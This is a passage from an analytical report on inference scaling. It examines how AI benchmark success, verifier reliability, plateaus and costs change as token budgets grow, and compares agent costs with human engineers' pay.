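| Benchmark | Share of tasks within reach | Success rate on those tasks | Generated tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 points | +61 points | No clear change |
| Short cybersecurity challenges | +49 points | +22 points | 75% fewer |
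| TerminalBench | +25 points | +15 points | 33% fewer |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | +22 points | No clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 points | No clear change | 49% fewer |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | +10 points | 19% fewer |

The improvement on FrontierMath looks very large, but it comes from the same 12 problems. On the larger sets, newer models mostly solved more tasks and solved them more consistently. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the cybersecurity challenges, the additional tasks tended to be hard.

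Efficiency improved less evenly. Newer models may solve harder tasks, which take more tokens and could hide any savings, so McFadyen and colleagues repeated the analysis using only tasks that every model had solved. The savings on the cybersecurity challenges shrank from 75% to 60%, those on TerminalBench grew slightly, and Humanity's Last Exam still showed no clear change. FrontierMath had only four such problems, too few to analyze.

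A 75% saving in tokens would by itself move one of the curves discussed earlier about 0.6 of a tenfold step to the left. At ten points per step, that adds about six points at any budget. The share of tasks within reach rose by 49 points, so most of the increase must come from tasks that older models would not have solved even with several times as many tokens.

### From ten million to 100 million

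Most of the evidence on slopes beyond 10 million tokens comes from cybersecurity. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that each doubling of total tokens, up to 50 million, added about the same amount to the success rate. Models first solved the 8% of tasks mentioned earlier between 10 million and 50 million tokens, a range that covers about 0.7 of a tenfold increase. The share of tasks solved at least once was therefore growing by about 11 points per tenfold increase, close to the rate on FrontierMath.

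According to AISI, many earlier models levelled off quickly because they lost track of their progress or could not recover from failures, and this changed with models released around November 2025. Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI, found continued gains up to 1,000 turns on its own tasks. AISI cautioned that results from METR suggest such gains may not continue for all software engineering.

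AISI also compared seven models on two longer simulated exercises. Performance rose linearly with the logarithm of tokens from 10 million to 100 million tokens, by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. On the longer exercise, the newest model completed an average of 9.8 of 32 steps with 10 million tokens. A 59% increase would bring that to 15.6 steps, raising the share of steps completed by 18 percentage points for one tenfold increase in tokens.

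When McFadyen and colleagues applied their one-point threshold to that exercise, however, two of the five models, the oldest and the newest, had levelled off by 100 million tokens. The oldest seems to have done all it could, while the newest had already completed most of the exercise. A flat curve can therefore mean that a model is too weak for a task or nearly strong enough to finish it.

The tasks that needed more than ten million tokens were long ones in which the agent had to act, look at the result and decide what to do next, such as The Last Ones, the longer exercise. Most exam questions don't need that many tokens, but the exhausted budgets on TerminalBench suggest that some ordinary command-line work does.

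### A billion tokens for one program

*MirrorCode*, which Epoch AI developed with METR, is a software benchmark with still larger budgets. An agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, but it can run the original, read the documentation and try out test inputs. A task counts as solved only if the new program produces exactly the same output as the original on every test, including the third or so that the agent never sees. The 25 programs range from small utilities to interpreters for programming languages.

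The original experiments allowed a billion tokens per attempt on all but the largest programs. AISI describes a recent model that used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not. Epoch AI allows ten billion tokens and seven days for its public leaderboard. Ten billion tokens is three tenfold increases beyond the ten million at which most of McFadyen and colleagues' curves end.

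Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours. Epoch AI estimates this would take a human engineer between 2 and 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, so they don't count as complete solutions under the strict rule. Another attempt, on one of the largest programs, ran for 19 days without human help.

Opus 4.7 led the benchmark with 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, though no model could solve the most complex tasks. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes an estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs. All the original programs are open source, so the models' training data probably included some of the code. Epoch AI checked for memorization and found that models succeeded on several programs they showed no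 sign of having memorized and failed on some they had, but it could not rule out that memorization affected the scores.

MirrorCode shows that a trajectory can remain useful at budgets far beyond ten million tokens, but a score at one such budget isn't enough to calculate the gain per tenfold increase. In February 2026, Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* pointed out that a model may do better on a given task because it thinks for longer, or may use more tokens because the task is bigger. Charts of scores against token use mix these two effects. Redwood Research expects the cost of tasks well within a model's ability to grow in proportion to their length, as it does for a person paid by the hour. A program of 16,000 lines takes a great many tokens however capable the model is, because the model has to write, run and correct all that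 code.

Most of the tokens at these budgets are also text that the model rereads. On Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026), where models rewrite programs in another language, Claude Sonnet 5.5 took first place in October 2026 with 69.8%, using an average of 352 million tokens and 3 hours 20 minutes per test. At 100 tokens a second, one trajectory could generate 1.2 million tokens in that time, or 0.34% of the total, close to the 0.365% in the engineer's log described earlier. The average test may therefore involve only a little over one million generated tokens.

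### When the plateau is out of reach

In his 2026 conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Noam Brown, who helped develop o1, argued that reporting one number per benchmark hides both what models can do and trends that matter for safety. He proposed that evaluators publish curves of performance against compute, and that developers' safety frameworks account for people who spend a great deal on inference.

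The measurements above support this for some tasks. Under McFadyen and colleagues' setup, a single score at 16,000 tokens would have described HealthBench performance almost perfectly. But on TerminalBench and the short cybersecurity challenges, every model was still improving at the largest budget, so the highest score is only a lower bound on what more tokens could achieve. Finding the plateau would mean raising the cap again, perhaps several times. With five trajectories on each of TerminalBench's 86 tasks, a cap of ten million tokens allows up to 4.3 billion tokens per model and condition, and a cap of 100 million allows up to 43 billion.

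Gains can also appear to plateau because tokens are measured on a linear scale. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) tracked agents that tried to improve other models by training them further. On GSM8K, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the remaining 11 million tokens added only 2.1 points. But the second half of any budget is one doubling, or about 0.3 of a tenfold increase, so 2.1 points is a rate of about seven points per tenfold increase. A steady gain per tenfold increase, continued over three such increases, would also deliver about 90% of the improvement in the first half of the budget.

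On HumanEval, a programming test, the first half of the tokens added 51.8 points and the second half added 9.8, or 33 points per tenfold increase. The paper concludes that extra tokens run into a clear ceiling. Its best evidence comes from AIME 2025, where about 14 million additional tokens produced one more correct answer, a difference small enough to be chance. On the other two tests, the agents would have had to use at least twice as many tokens to show whether they had reached a ceiling.

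## Where extra tokens stop helping or reduce accuracy

Some accuracy curves flatten as generated tokens increase, and a few turn downward. A model may abandon a right answer, or generate one that is not selected. It may have no sign that its answer is wrong, or be unable to solve the problem. The test may also stop the model before it finishes. These causes can produce similar curves but need different remedies.

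### Chains of thought that run too long

*When More Thinking Hurts* measures how AIME scores change as a single chain of thought gets longer. The researchers tested the two 32-billion-parameter models, R1-32B and s1-32B, on 60 problems. To make a model use its whole budget of generated tokens, they added the word "Wait" whenever it was about to finish early. When the budget ran out, they forced an answer.

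| Tokens | R1-32B | s1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% | 24.8% |
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 33.2% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 41.8% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 47.6% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 45.8% |

Between 500 and 12,000 tokens, R1-32B's accuracy rose 20 points per tenfold increase in tokens. It then fell 0.9 points, or about half a problem out of 60, while s1-32B's fell by about one problem. On the science questions in GPQA Diamond, R1-32B fell from 55.6% at 10,000 tokens to 53.1% at 16,000, a drop of about five of the 198 questions. These results are good evidence that accuracy levels off but weaker evidence that it then declines.

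The researchers also counted how often answers changed, but those counts don't fit the study's scores. They report 79 changes from right to wrong and 24 from wrong to right between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens, a net loss of 55 answers. The test score fell by only half a problem over the same range, so at least one set of figures must be wrong. The researchers also read 80 cases in which a right answer became wrong, and judged that in 54 of them the model had explicitly reconsidered and rejected the right answer. On one counting problem, R1-32B had the correct answer, 220, at 4,000 tokens, but at 8,000 it changed the answer to 198 after concluding that some cases had been counted twice.

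Further reasoning does more harm when most answers are already right. Suppose each extra round of reasoning corrects 5% of the wrong answers and spoils 5% of the right ones. A model that scores 30% would then gain 2 points, while one that scores 80% would lose 3. This would explain why accuracy peaked earlier on easy problems in the study. On a set of 500 MATH problems, the best token budget was about 1,000 for the easiest level and 7,500 for the hardest.

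Longer reasoning can do more harm when the question contains irrelevant material. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy, and tested nine reasoning models on them. In one kind of question, the model has an apple and an orange and must say how many fruits it has. The answer is always two, but the question also includes up to five distractors, which are either statements about probabilities or snippets of Python code. Claude Opus 4 was almost perfect with little or no reasoning. With longer reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when the distractors were mathematical and to about 80% when they were code. The written reasoning often included the simple answer and then returned to the distractors.

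The researchers compared shorter and longer reasoning by asking for more or less of it in the prompt and, separately, by sorting five ordinary answers to each question by length. Opus 4 did worse with longer reasoning in both comparisons. On questions with five mathematical distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% as its reasoning got longer, but only in the comparison of ordinary answers. The long answers may therefore have been a result of R1's confusion rather than its cause. OpenAI's o3 did better on the questions with code when the prompt asked for more reasoning.

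Longer reasoning also lowered accuracy on logic puzzles. When models predicted grades, it led them to rely on plausible but irrelevant features, although a few worked examples in the prompt largely fixed this. On standard arithmetic tests such as GSM8K, accuracy stayed high however long the models reasoned. Since Gema and colleagues designed their tasks to expose failures, we can't infer from the results how common such failures are in ordinary work.

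All these models are small or now fairly old. McFadyen and colleagues tested somewhat newer models that could work for millions of tokens, but each call allowed at most 16,000 tokens of reasoning, the amount at which accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam reportedly peaks. These long runs therefore consist of many shorter stretches of reasoning and don't show what happens in one unbroken chain of a million tokens. Without feedback, the models still sometimes replaced good answers with worse ones on HealthBench. On SWE-Bench Pro, they generally kept a correct solution once they found it, perhaps because they could run the code.

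### Right answers that nobody picks out

Mistakes in one attempt don't affect the next, but someone has to choose among the answers. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, doesn't account for the difficulty of choosing. A common method is majority voting, which returns the most frequent answer.

Suppose a model attempts a problem many times and a vote selects its most common answer. If the model is right 30% of the time but gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, 1,000 attempts will almost certainly include the right answer, but the vote will almost certainly select the wrong one. If the model is right 30% of the time on another problem and gives no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time, the vote will almost always be correct. More attempts therefore push accuracy on each problem toward 0% or 100%. After that, overall accuracy stays at the share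 of problems on which the right answer is the most common one.

Bay and Yearick compared voting with coverage in existing logs of repeated attempts. The logs had 10,000 attempts per problem for GSM8K and 256 for the MATH set.

| Test and model | One attempt | Majority vote | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 77% | 87% | 100% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 93% | 97% | 100% |
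| 500 MATH problems, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 27% | 45% | 88% |

On the MATH problems, voting gained about 10 points per tenfold increase in attempts up to 64 attempts, and hardly anything beyond that, while coverage gained about 25 points per tenfold increase over the whole range. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems. More than half of the problems that voting got right were ones the model usually got wrong, but its wrong answers varied so much that the correct answer was still the most common.

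These are small models, but larger ones also have trouble choosing among their attempts. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that search the web, write code, reason over long texts and use other tools. Going from one attempt to four raised coverage by roughly half on average. The agents then judged their own attempts, compared them in pairs or took a vote. With all three methods, accuracy stayed below coverage, and in some cases the choices became worse as the number of attempts grew. GPT-5, used as an outside judge, generally did worse than the models did at judging their own work.

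### Checkers that accept wrong answers

With an automatic checker, such as a set of tests for a program, a model can keep trying until an attempt passes. If the checker accepts every right answer and no wrong ones, the final accuracy equals coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. Formal proof checkers come close to this, but most checkers accept some wrong answers. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that such a checker limits accuracy however many attempts the model makes.

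Let p be the chance that an attempt is right, and f the checker's false-positive rate, meaning the share of wrong answers it accepts. If it also accepts every right answer, then

chance that the accepted answer is right = p / (p + f × (1 − p))

The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. More attempts raise the chance that at least one passes, but not the chance that a passing attempt is correct.

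Stroebl and colleagues give figures for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. About 58% of the exercises were easy, with 87% of attempts correct, and 42% were hard, with 13% correct. The tests accepted a quarter of the wrong programs. These figures imply that an accepted program is right 96% of the time on an easy exercise and 37% of the time on a hard one, so the model's overall accuracy can't exceed 72%.

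| Attempts allowed | Coverage | Right program accepted | Wrong program accepted | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 56% | 11% | 33% |
| 10 | 90% | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| 100 | 100% | 72% | 28% | 0% |

The first tenfold increase in attempts adds 15 points, but the next adds only about 0.2. Most programs accepted in later attempts are wrong answers to hard exercises, because the model has already solved the easy ones. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the best limit is two attempts, even if compute is free.

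For very hard problems, the checker has to be extremely reliable. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and the checker accepts 1% of wrong answers, about ten wrong answers will pass for every right one. In the earlier example, the test had problems spread evenly from p = 1 to p = 0.00001, and coverage grew by about 20 points per tenfold increase in attempts. With a false-positive rate of 1%, final accuracy on that test could never exceed 40%. With a rate of 0.1% the limit would be 60%, and with 0.01% it would be 79%. To keep gaining 20 points from each tenfold increase in attempts, the false-positive rate would also have to fall by a factor of ten each time.

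Stroebl and colleagues ran a much more thorough set of tests on the programs that passed the basic ones. One program was meant to return the positive numbers in a list but also rounded them down to whole numbers. It passed because the basic tests contained only whole numbers. Weaker models produced more of these false positives, so some of these models couldn't have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. When the harm from a wrong program was set at four times the benefit of a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they analysed.

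The false-positive rate varies by task, though, and can be lowered. Much of the effect in these experiments came from exercises with poor tests, which better tests would fix. One can also spend some of the tokens on checking answers. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, had models generate many answers and verify them directly. Results kept improving as they scaled this up, and Gemini 1.5 Pro overtook o1-preview on reasoning tests.

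An unreliable checker can do more harm when used earlier in the process. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, a checker selected which partial solutions two 7-billion-parameter models should continue. This worked better than plain repeated sampling when the number of samples was small, but worse when it was large. The checker may discard steps that would have led to a right answer, whereas a checker applied only at the end can still find that answer among many.

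A grader that accepts some wrong answers can also make extra attempts look more useful than they are. The grader that McFadyen and colleagues used for Humanity's Last Exam accepted only 0.05% of wrong answers. Even that error rate could, in the worst case, make 0.5% of unsolved questions look solved after ten attempts, 4.9% after 100 and 39% after 1,000.

Their HealthBench grader was much noisier. Compared with the consensus of two stronger models, its score was more than 0.2 too high on 17% of answers and more than 0.2 too low on 18%, on a scale where a perfect answer scores 1. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out, which is true when scores are averaged but not when only the best of several answers counts. If the errors were independent, there would be an 84% chance that at least one of ten answers was scored more than 0.2 too high. Some of HealthBench's large gain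 from parallel attempts, from 50% to 78%, may therefore be grading noise.

### Feedback on submitted answers

Oracle feedback marks each of the model's submissions as correct or incorrect, as a perfect checker would. McFadyen and colleagues measured how much the success rate rose between the first submission and the last, with and without this feedback.

| Benchmark | Gain with feedback | Gain without feedback |
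|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.2 points | 9.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16.0 points | 12.7 points |
| HealthBench | 15.7 points | 12.7 points |
| TerminalBench | 12.4 points | 8.4 points |
| FrontierMath | 7.5 points | 5.3 points |

On Humanity's Last Exam, the models solved about 24% of questions with their first submission. This rose to about 50% with feedback and 33% without it. Between 64,000 and five million total tokens, success rose by about 8 percentage points per tenfold increase with feedback and about 4 without.

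McFadyen and colleagues compared how often runs on the same task eventually succeeded and found that feedback made a statistically significant difference only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On TerminalBench and FrontierMath, models can run commands or code, so they get some feedback anyway. The FrontierMath result is also weak evidence either way because it comes from only 12 problems.

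Feedback seems to help mainly by giving the model a reason to try another answer when one is wrong. Without it, nearly all runs on Humanity's Last Exam ended with the model repeating an answer. Reaching 90% of the total gain took about 13 submissions on this exam, compared with three on FrontierMath. Some of the extra successes may be lucky guesses. McFadyen and colleagues excluded multiple-choice questions to make guessing harder, but a question whose answer is a small whole number can also have few plausible answers.

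The gains without feedback are harder to use than they look in the table, because a user would still have to work out which submission was right. Oracle feedback avoids that problem, but it is realistic only when tests or a proof checker can verify the work, which excludes research without a known answer and most medical advice.

### Problems beyond the model's reach

If a model has no chance of solving a problem, generating more tokens won't help, although repeated failure can't prove that the chance is zero. A model may have no chance because the answer depends on a fact it never learned and can't look up or work out, or because the task needs a tool it doesn't have. McFadyen and colleagues suggest missing knowledge, the grader and the agent program as possible reasons for the flat curves on HealthBench.

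Li and colleagues proposed a statistical test for deciding where the gains from a longer run end. They built a benchmark of 496 long tasks from existing benchmarks and gave the agents tools for every type of task at once. Whenever an agent tried to finish early, the software prompted it to continue until its context reached a set budget, which counted both the text the model had generated and the tool results in its history. Agents restarted the task from the beginning for each larger budget. Most agents improved at first and then levelled off or got worse, while some fluctuated or declined from the start.

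The test compares results on the same tasks at two neighbouring budgets. For each task, d is the success rate at the larger budget minus the success rate at the smaller one. The lower end of the likely range for the true gain is

C = average of d − 1.645 × standard error

with a small correction because the sample covers only part of the original benchmarks. If C is above zero, the gain is statistically significant at the 5% level. The plateau begins at the largest budget that still brought a significant gain over the one before it.

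Li and colleagues applied this to Qwen3-235B on 189 search tasks, with one run per task at budgets of 64,000, 80,000, 96,000, 112,000 and 128,000 tokens. The first three increases brought significant gains. For the increase from 112,000 to 128,000, C was −4.5 points, so they placed the plateau at 112,000 tokens.

This means that they did not detect a further gain, though there may have been one. Going from 112,000 to 128,000 tokens is 0.058 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so a steady gain of ten points per tenfold increase would add only 0.6 points. If 15% of the tasks changed between success and failure, the average gain would have to exceed about 4.4 points to be statistically significant. Testing more tasks could therefore move the plateau to a larger budget without any change in the model. McFadyen and colleagues' threshold of one point per tenfold increase is at least based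 on the size of the remaining gain, although their estimates are noisy too.

Because agents reread their history, an agent that adds 2,000 new tokens per call, as in the earlier example, can use about three million tokens in total by the time its context reaches 112,000 tokens.

Li and colleagues believe the plateau is an inherent limit of longer runs. They tried having the model summarize its progress before each turn, and separately gave it feedback from GPT-5. Each could raise scores, but the curves still flattened or fell. They did not test methods that compress the history to make room for more work. McFadyen and colleagues used compression, and on TerminalBench all six of their models were still improving at ten million total tokens. The models and tasks differ, but the comparison suggests part of Li and colleagues' plateau may come from overlong histories.

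### Plateaus that come from the test

A test's turn limit can produce a plateau even when the model could have made further progress. Public evaluations on SWE-Bench Pro limit agents to between 50 and 250 turns. With a 50-turn limit, a typical run in McFadyen and colleagues' experiment would have stopped at about 473,000 total tokens, so the curve would look flat at every larger token budget.

Time limits have the same effect, especially when an agent spends much of its time waiting for programs to finish. Some limits apply to the answer itself. On FrontierMath, submitted code must finish within 30 seconds, so a correct method that takes a minute fails no matter how many tokens the model used to find it. Poor summaries of earlier work can also flatten a curve, because an agent that loses track of what it has tried may use its extra tokens repeating it.

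The rule for ending a run also affects the result. McFadyen and colleagues stopped runs when the model repeated itself, which saves tokens, but some of those runs might have reached a different answer later. Most published results don't include enough detail to rule out such causes. Of the 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues reviewed, 57 did not state a turn limit and 47 did not state a time limit.

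To tell whether the model or the test is the limit, an evaluator can start by checking how the failed runs ended. If most ran out of turns or time, the evaluator should raise that limit and change nothing else. If most ran out of tokens, the budget was too small to show a plateau. For agents that compress their history, the evaluator can also check whether the summaries left out something important.

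If most runs ended because the model kept giving the same answer, the evaluator can split the same number of tokens among several new attempts. Higher coverage would suggest that the single run had got stuck, as long as the grader is reliable. The evaluator can also check by giving the model oracle feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Opus 4 levelled off before five million tokens without feedback but was still improving at five million with it, so the plateau was not a firm limit on what the model could solve.

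Testing a newer model under the same conditions can also help show whether a plateau comes from the model or the test setup. The two oldest models on FrontierMath, for example, probably plateaued early because they were less capable, since newer ones generally got further with the same tools and limits. If no model can solve a task, someone still has to check that the task is possible and that its grader accepts a correct answer.

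## What each tenfold increase costs and whether it can continue

Each tenfold increase in generated tokens multiplies their cost by ten. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $40 per million output tokens, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same price for that model. At that price, a 100-token answer costs 0.4 cents and a ten-million-token answer costs $400. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists Google's Gemini 4 Neon at $15 per million, so ten million tokens cost $150.

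Reading tokens costs much less than generating them. OpenAI charges separately for input, cached input and output. For GPT-6.2 Astra, new input costs $8 per million tokens, or $10 if OpenAI stores it for reuse. Rereading stored input costs 40 cents per million tokens, a hundredth of the price of output.

This matters a great deal for agents, which mostly reread. If ten million total tokens had the same mix as the engineer's coding log described at the start, GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $10:

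| Part of the total | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text reread from the cache | 9.48 million | $0.40 | $3.79 |
| New text read and stored | 484,000 | $10 | $4.84 |
| Generated text | 36,500 | $40 | $1.46 |
| All | 10 million | | $10.09 |

Without the cache, the same work would cost about $81. Ten million tokens can therefore cost $400, $81 or $10, depending on what kinds of tokens they are.

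The next table gives the cost of each budget in the report. It converts dollars into human time at $120 an hour for a software engineer, a rate Ord read off a chart by METR for *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025).

| Tokens | Cost if the model generates all of them | Engineer's time for the same money | Cost as an agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $0.004 | 0.1 seconds | |
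| 1,000 | $0.04 | 1 second | |
| 10,000 | $0.40 | 12 seconds | |
| 100,000 | $4 | 2 minutes | $0.10 |
| 1 million | $40 | 20 minutes | $1 |
| 10 million | $400 | 3 h 20 min | $10 |

Suppose each tenfold step adds ten percentage points to the chance of success. The first step costs an extra 3.6 cents, so it pays off if a success is worth more than 36 cents. The fifth costs an extra $360, so it pays off if a success is worth more than $3,600, or 30 hours of the engineer's time. If an agent uses those tokens mostly for rereading, the fifth step costs only about $9 and pays off if a success is worth more than about $91.

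An agent's bill can also grow faster than the amount of work it does. In the earlier example, where each call adds 2,000 tokens to the history, 100 calls cost about $7.90 at these prices and 200 calls cost about $23.70. Rereading the history accounts for half of the first bill and two thirds of the second. Compaction limits this growth.

List prices also depend on how long the customer can wait. Anthropic charges twice as much for a mode that runs up to 2.5 times as fast, which could cut 28 hours of writing to about 11 and would raise the price from $400 to $800. OpenAI takes 30% off if the customer can wait two hours for a result and 40% off if the customer can wait eight. Prices sometimes rise, too. Google listed Gemini 4 Carbon at an introductory $10 per million output tokens through 30 November 2026 and $20 from 1 December.

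### The same task done by a person

AISI's cybersecurity results allow a comparison of these costs with an engineer's pay for the same work. The best current models had an 80% time horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million total tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. At the mix and prices above, the two budgets cost about $2.50 and $50. An engineer paid $120 an hour would cost $240 for 2 hours and $1,680 for 14 hours.

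Spending 20 times as much therefore raised the agent's cost from about 1% of the human's to about 3%. These percentages are rough, because the token mix comes from a different kind of work. They also leave out the one attempt in five that fails and the time someone needs to check the result. An hour of checking would cost more than twice as much as the tokens.

The comparison looks similar for very long programming tasks. A billion total tokens, the usual allowance in MirrorCode's original experiments, would cost about $1,000. Rebuilding gotree would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks, which would cost $9,600 to $81,600 at 40 hours a week.

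### What o3's puzzles cost

Inference can also cost far more than human work. In December 2024, o3 set a record on the ARC-AGI puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that o3 scored 75.7% with 6 attempts per puzzle, using about 335,000 tokens on each puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, using 57 million. That is a gain of about 5 points per tenfold increase in tokens.

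Nobody knows exactly what this cost, because OpenAI never sold that version of o3. Estimates for the larger run have changed with the assumed price, though the run itself has not. The first estimate was about $3,000 per puzzle. In March 2025, ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, another OpenAI model, and the estimate rose to perhaps $30,000, as BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reported. ARC Prize now uses o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens, which gives $4,560.

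At that price, the extra attempts cost about $453,000 across 100 puzzles and solved about 12 more of them. That is roughly $38,000 per additional solution, compared with the about $5 per puzzle that ARC Prize had paid people.

Two years later, o3's score is no longer exceptional. Claude Opus 5 reached 97.5% on the same test, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), which describes the cost only as slightly higher than that of earlier leading models. The current price of o3's score can only be estimated roughly from general trends. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, $4,560 would fall to between $46 and $182 over two years.

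Even at GPT-6.2 Astra's price, 57 million generated tokens would cost $2,280 per puzzle, compared with the $5 paid to a person. Most of the saving has to come from models that need fewer tokens. At that price, a model would have to solve each puzzle in 125,000 tokens to match the $5.

### Ord's case that the cost will last

Ord argues that developers are running out of cheap ways to improve models through training. If so, further gains will have to come from longer outputs, which add to the cost every time someone uses the model.

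Ord starts from the claim that most of reasoning models' gains came from longer outputs. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), he compares Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with an October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5, which he assumes was the base for Sonnet 3.7. He draws a line through Sonnet 3.7's scores at different output lengths and measures how far below the line the older model falls at its own output length. He attributes this gap to training and the rest of the gain to longer outputs.

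| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer outputs | Share from longer outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The longer outputs on MATH used up to 30 times as many tokens. Researchers at Epoch AI had earlier tested Sonnet 3.7 with its reasoning turned off and attributed about half of the gain to training. But its answers were still about twice as long as the older model's, so part of that half also came from extra tokens.

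Ord's split is a reasonable way to work out who pays for the gain, though it covers only one pair of models. It is less useful for explaining what caused the gain. The older model could not have made good use of 30 times as many tokens, whereas Sonnet 3.7 learned to do so in training. One could therefore credit training with nearly all of the improvement and still accept all of Ord's measurements.

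Ord next argues that reinforcement learning brings much smaller returns than inference. In o1's two charts, 100 times as much inference compute raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. He concludes that matching a hundredfold increase in inference takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

The chart gives a factor somewhat smaller than 10,000. Reinforcement learning added 16.5 points per tenfold increase, so a rise of 60 points would take 3.6 such increases, or a factor of about 4,300. Ord's second source, a chart of o1's and o3's training, shows a rise from 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases, which implies a factor of about 7,400 for the same 60 points. Rounding to 10,000 leaves the conclusion much the same.

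Ord also found that o3 needed about a third as many tokens as o1 for the same score, as he would expect from ten times as much reinforcement learning. GPT-5 improved on o3 by a similar amount, but this is weaker evidence because Ord had to assume that its training had also grown tenfold.

Increasing reinforcement learning added little to the cost of training at first, because developers had done hardly any of it. In Ord's illustration, a tenfold increase raised the total cost from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of the initial training on text. Once the two parts cost the same, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning makes training 5.5 times as expensive overall. xAI suggested in July 2025 that Grok 4 had reached that point. Ord thought other leading developers were close, with room for perhaps another tenfold or hundredfold increase.

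METR's chart shows how each model's 50% time horizon grows as METR lets it spend more per task. Ord divided the spending by the horizon to get a cost per hour of human work, so a model that spends $20 to reach a two-hour horizon costs $10 an hour. For each model, this hourly cost is lowest at a particular level of spending. Up to that level, the horizon grows proportionally faster than the spending, and beyond it the horizon grows more slowly until it levels off.

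At their cheapest points, the models cost between $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 an hour (o3). Nearer the plateau, they often cost 10 to 100 times as much. Grok 4's cost rose to $13 an hour. GPT-5 cost $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour for two-hour ones. o3's cost reached $350 an hour for tasks of an hour and a half, its full horizon, where it fails half the time.

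GPT-5's figures imply that spending rose from about $10 to $240 per task while the horizon grew 2.7 times. At that rate, the horizon doubles with each tenfold increase in spending, about half the growth that AISI's cybersecurity results showed for newer models.

Models in the chart with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour, both at their cheapest point and near the plateau. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, in which case METR's trend would show what is possible long before it becomes affordable. He also noted that METR had estimated the prices of o3 and GPT-5 from o1's, so their true costs could be several times lower. The chart covers only a handful of models, and these two are among the most expensive.

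### Whether agents are becoming more expensive than people

Redwood Research's objection builds on its distinction between thinking longer about a task and taking on a bigger one. Redwood would use the term "inference scaling" only when the cost of running a model on a given task rises as a fraction of what a human would cost. By this definition, most of the growth in token use might not be inference scaling.

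An agent can take on bigger tasks without becoming less competitive, as long as its cost grows no faster than a person's. But gains from spending a larger fraction of the human cost run out as the agent's cost approaches a person's. Redwood Research expects a model's cost to grow faster than the length of the task only near the limit of the model's ability, and a better model moves that limit to longer tasks.

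Ord had made the same comparison. His hourly cost divides spending by the time the task takes a human, and he wrote that if spending and task length both grew threefold a year, agents would stay equally competitive. The two sides largely agree on what to measure but disagree about whether the cost relative to a human has been rising. Redwood Research suspected that it mostly had not risen during 2025, with exceptions such as the advances behind gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But its curves used invented data, so they illustrate the idea but don't test it.

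A later reanalysis of METR's data did test it by dividing the estimated cost of each successful run by the cost of a human doing the task. Near their 50% horizons, current models cost roughly 3% as much as a human, and this share had not risen from one model to the next.

It also explained why Ord's figures were so much higher. METR's chart limits the spending on each task, but successes on much longer tasks also help raise the estimated horizon. GPT-5's successes on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but its estimated horizon reached that range only when the limit exceeded $10. Dividing the limit by the horizon therefore overstates the cost of a two-hour task, because it includes money that only longer tasks needed. This is a good objection to Ord's hourly figures, and probably to the trend he saw in them, since the size of the error varied widely between models.

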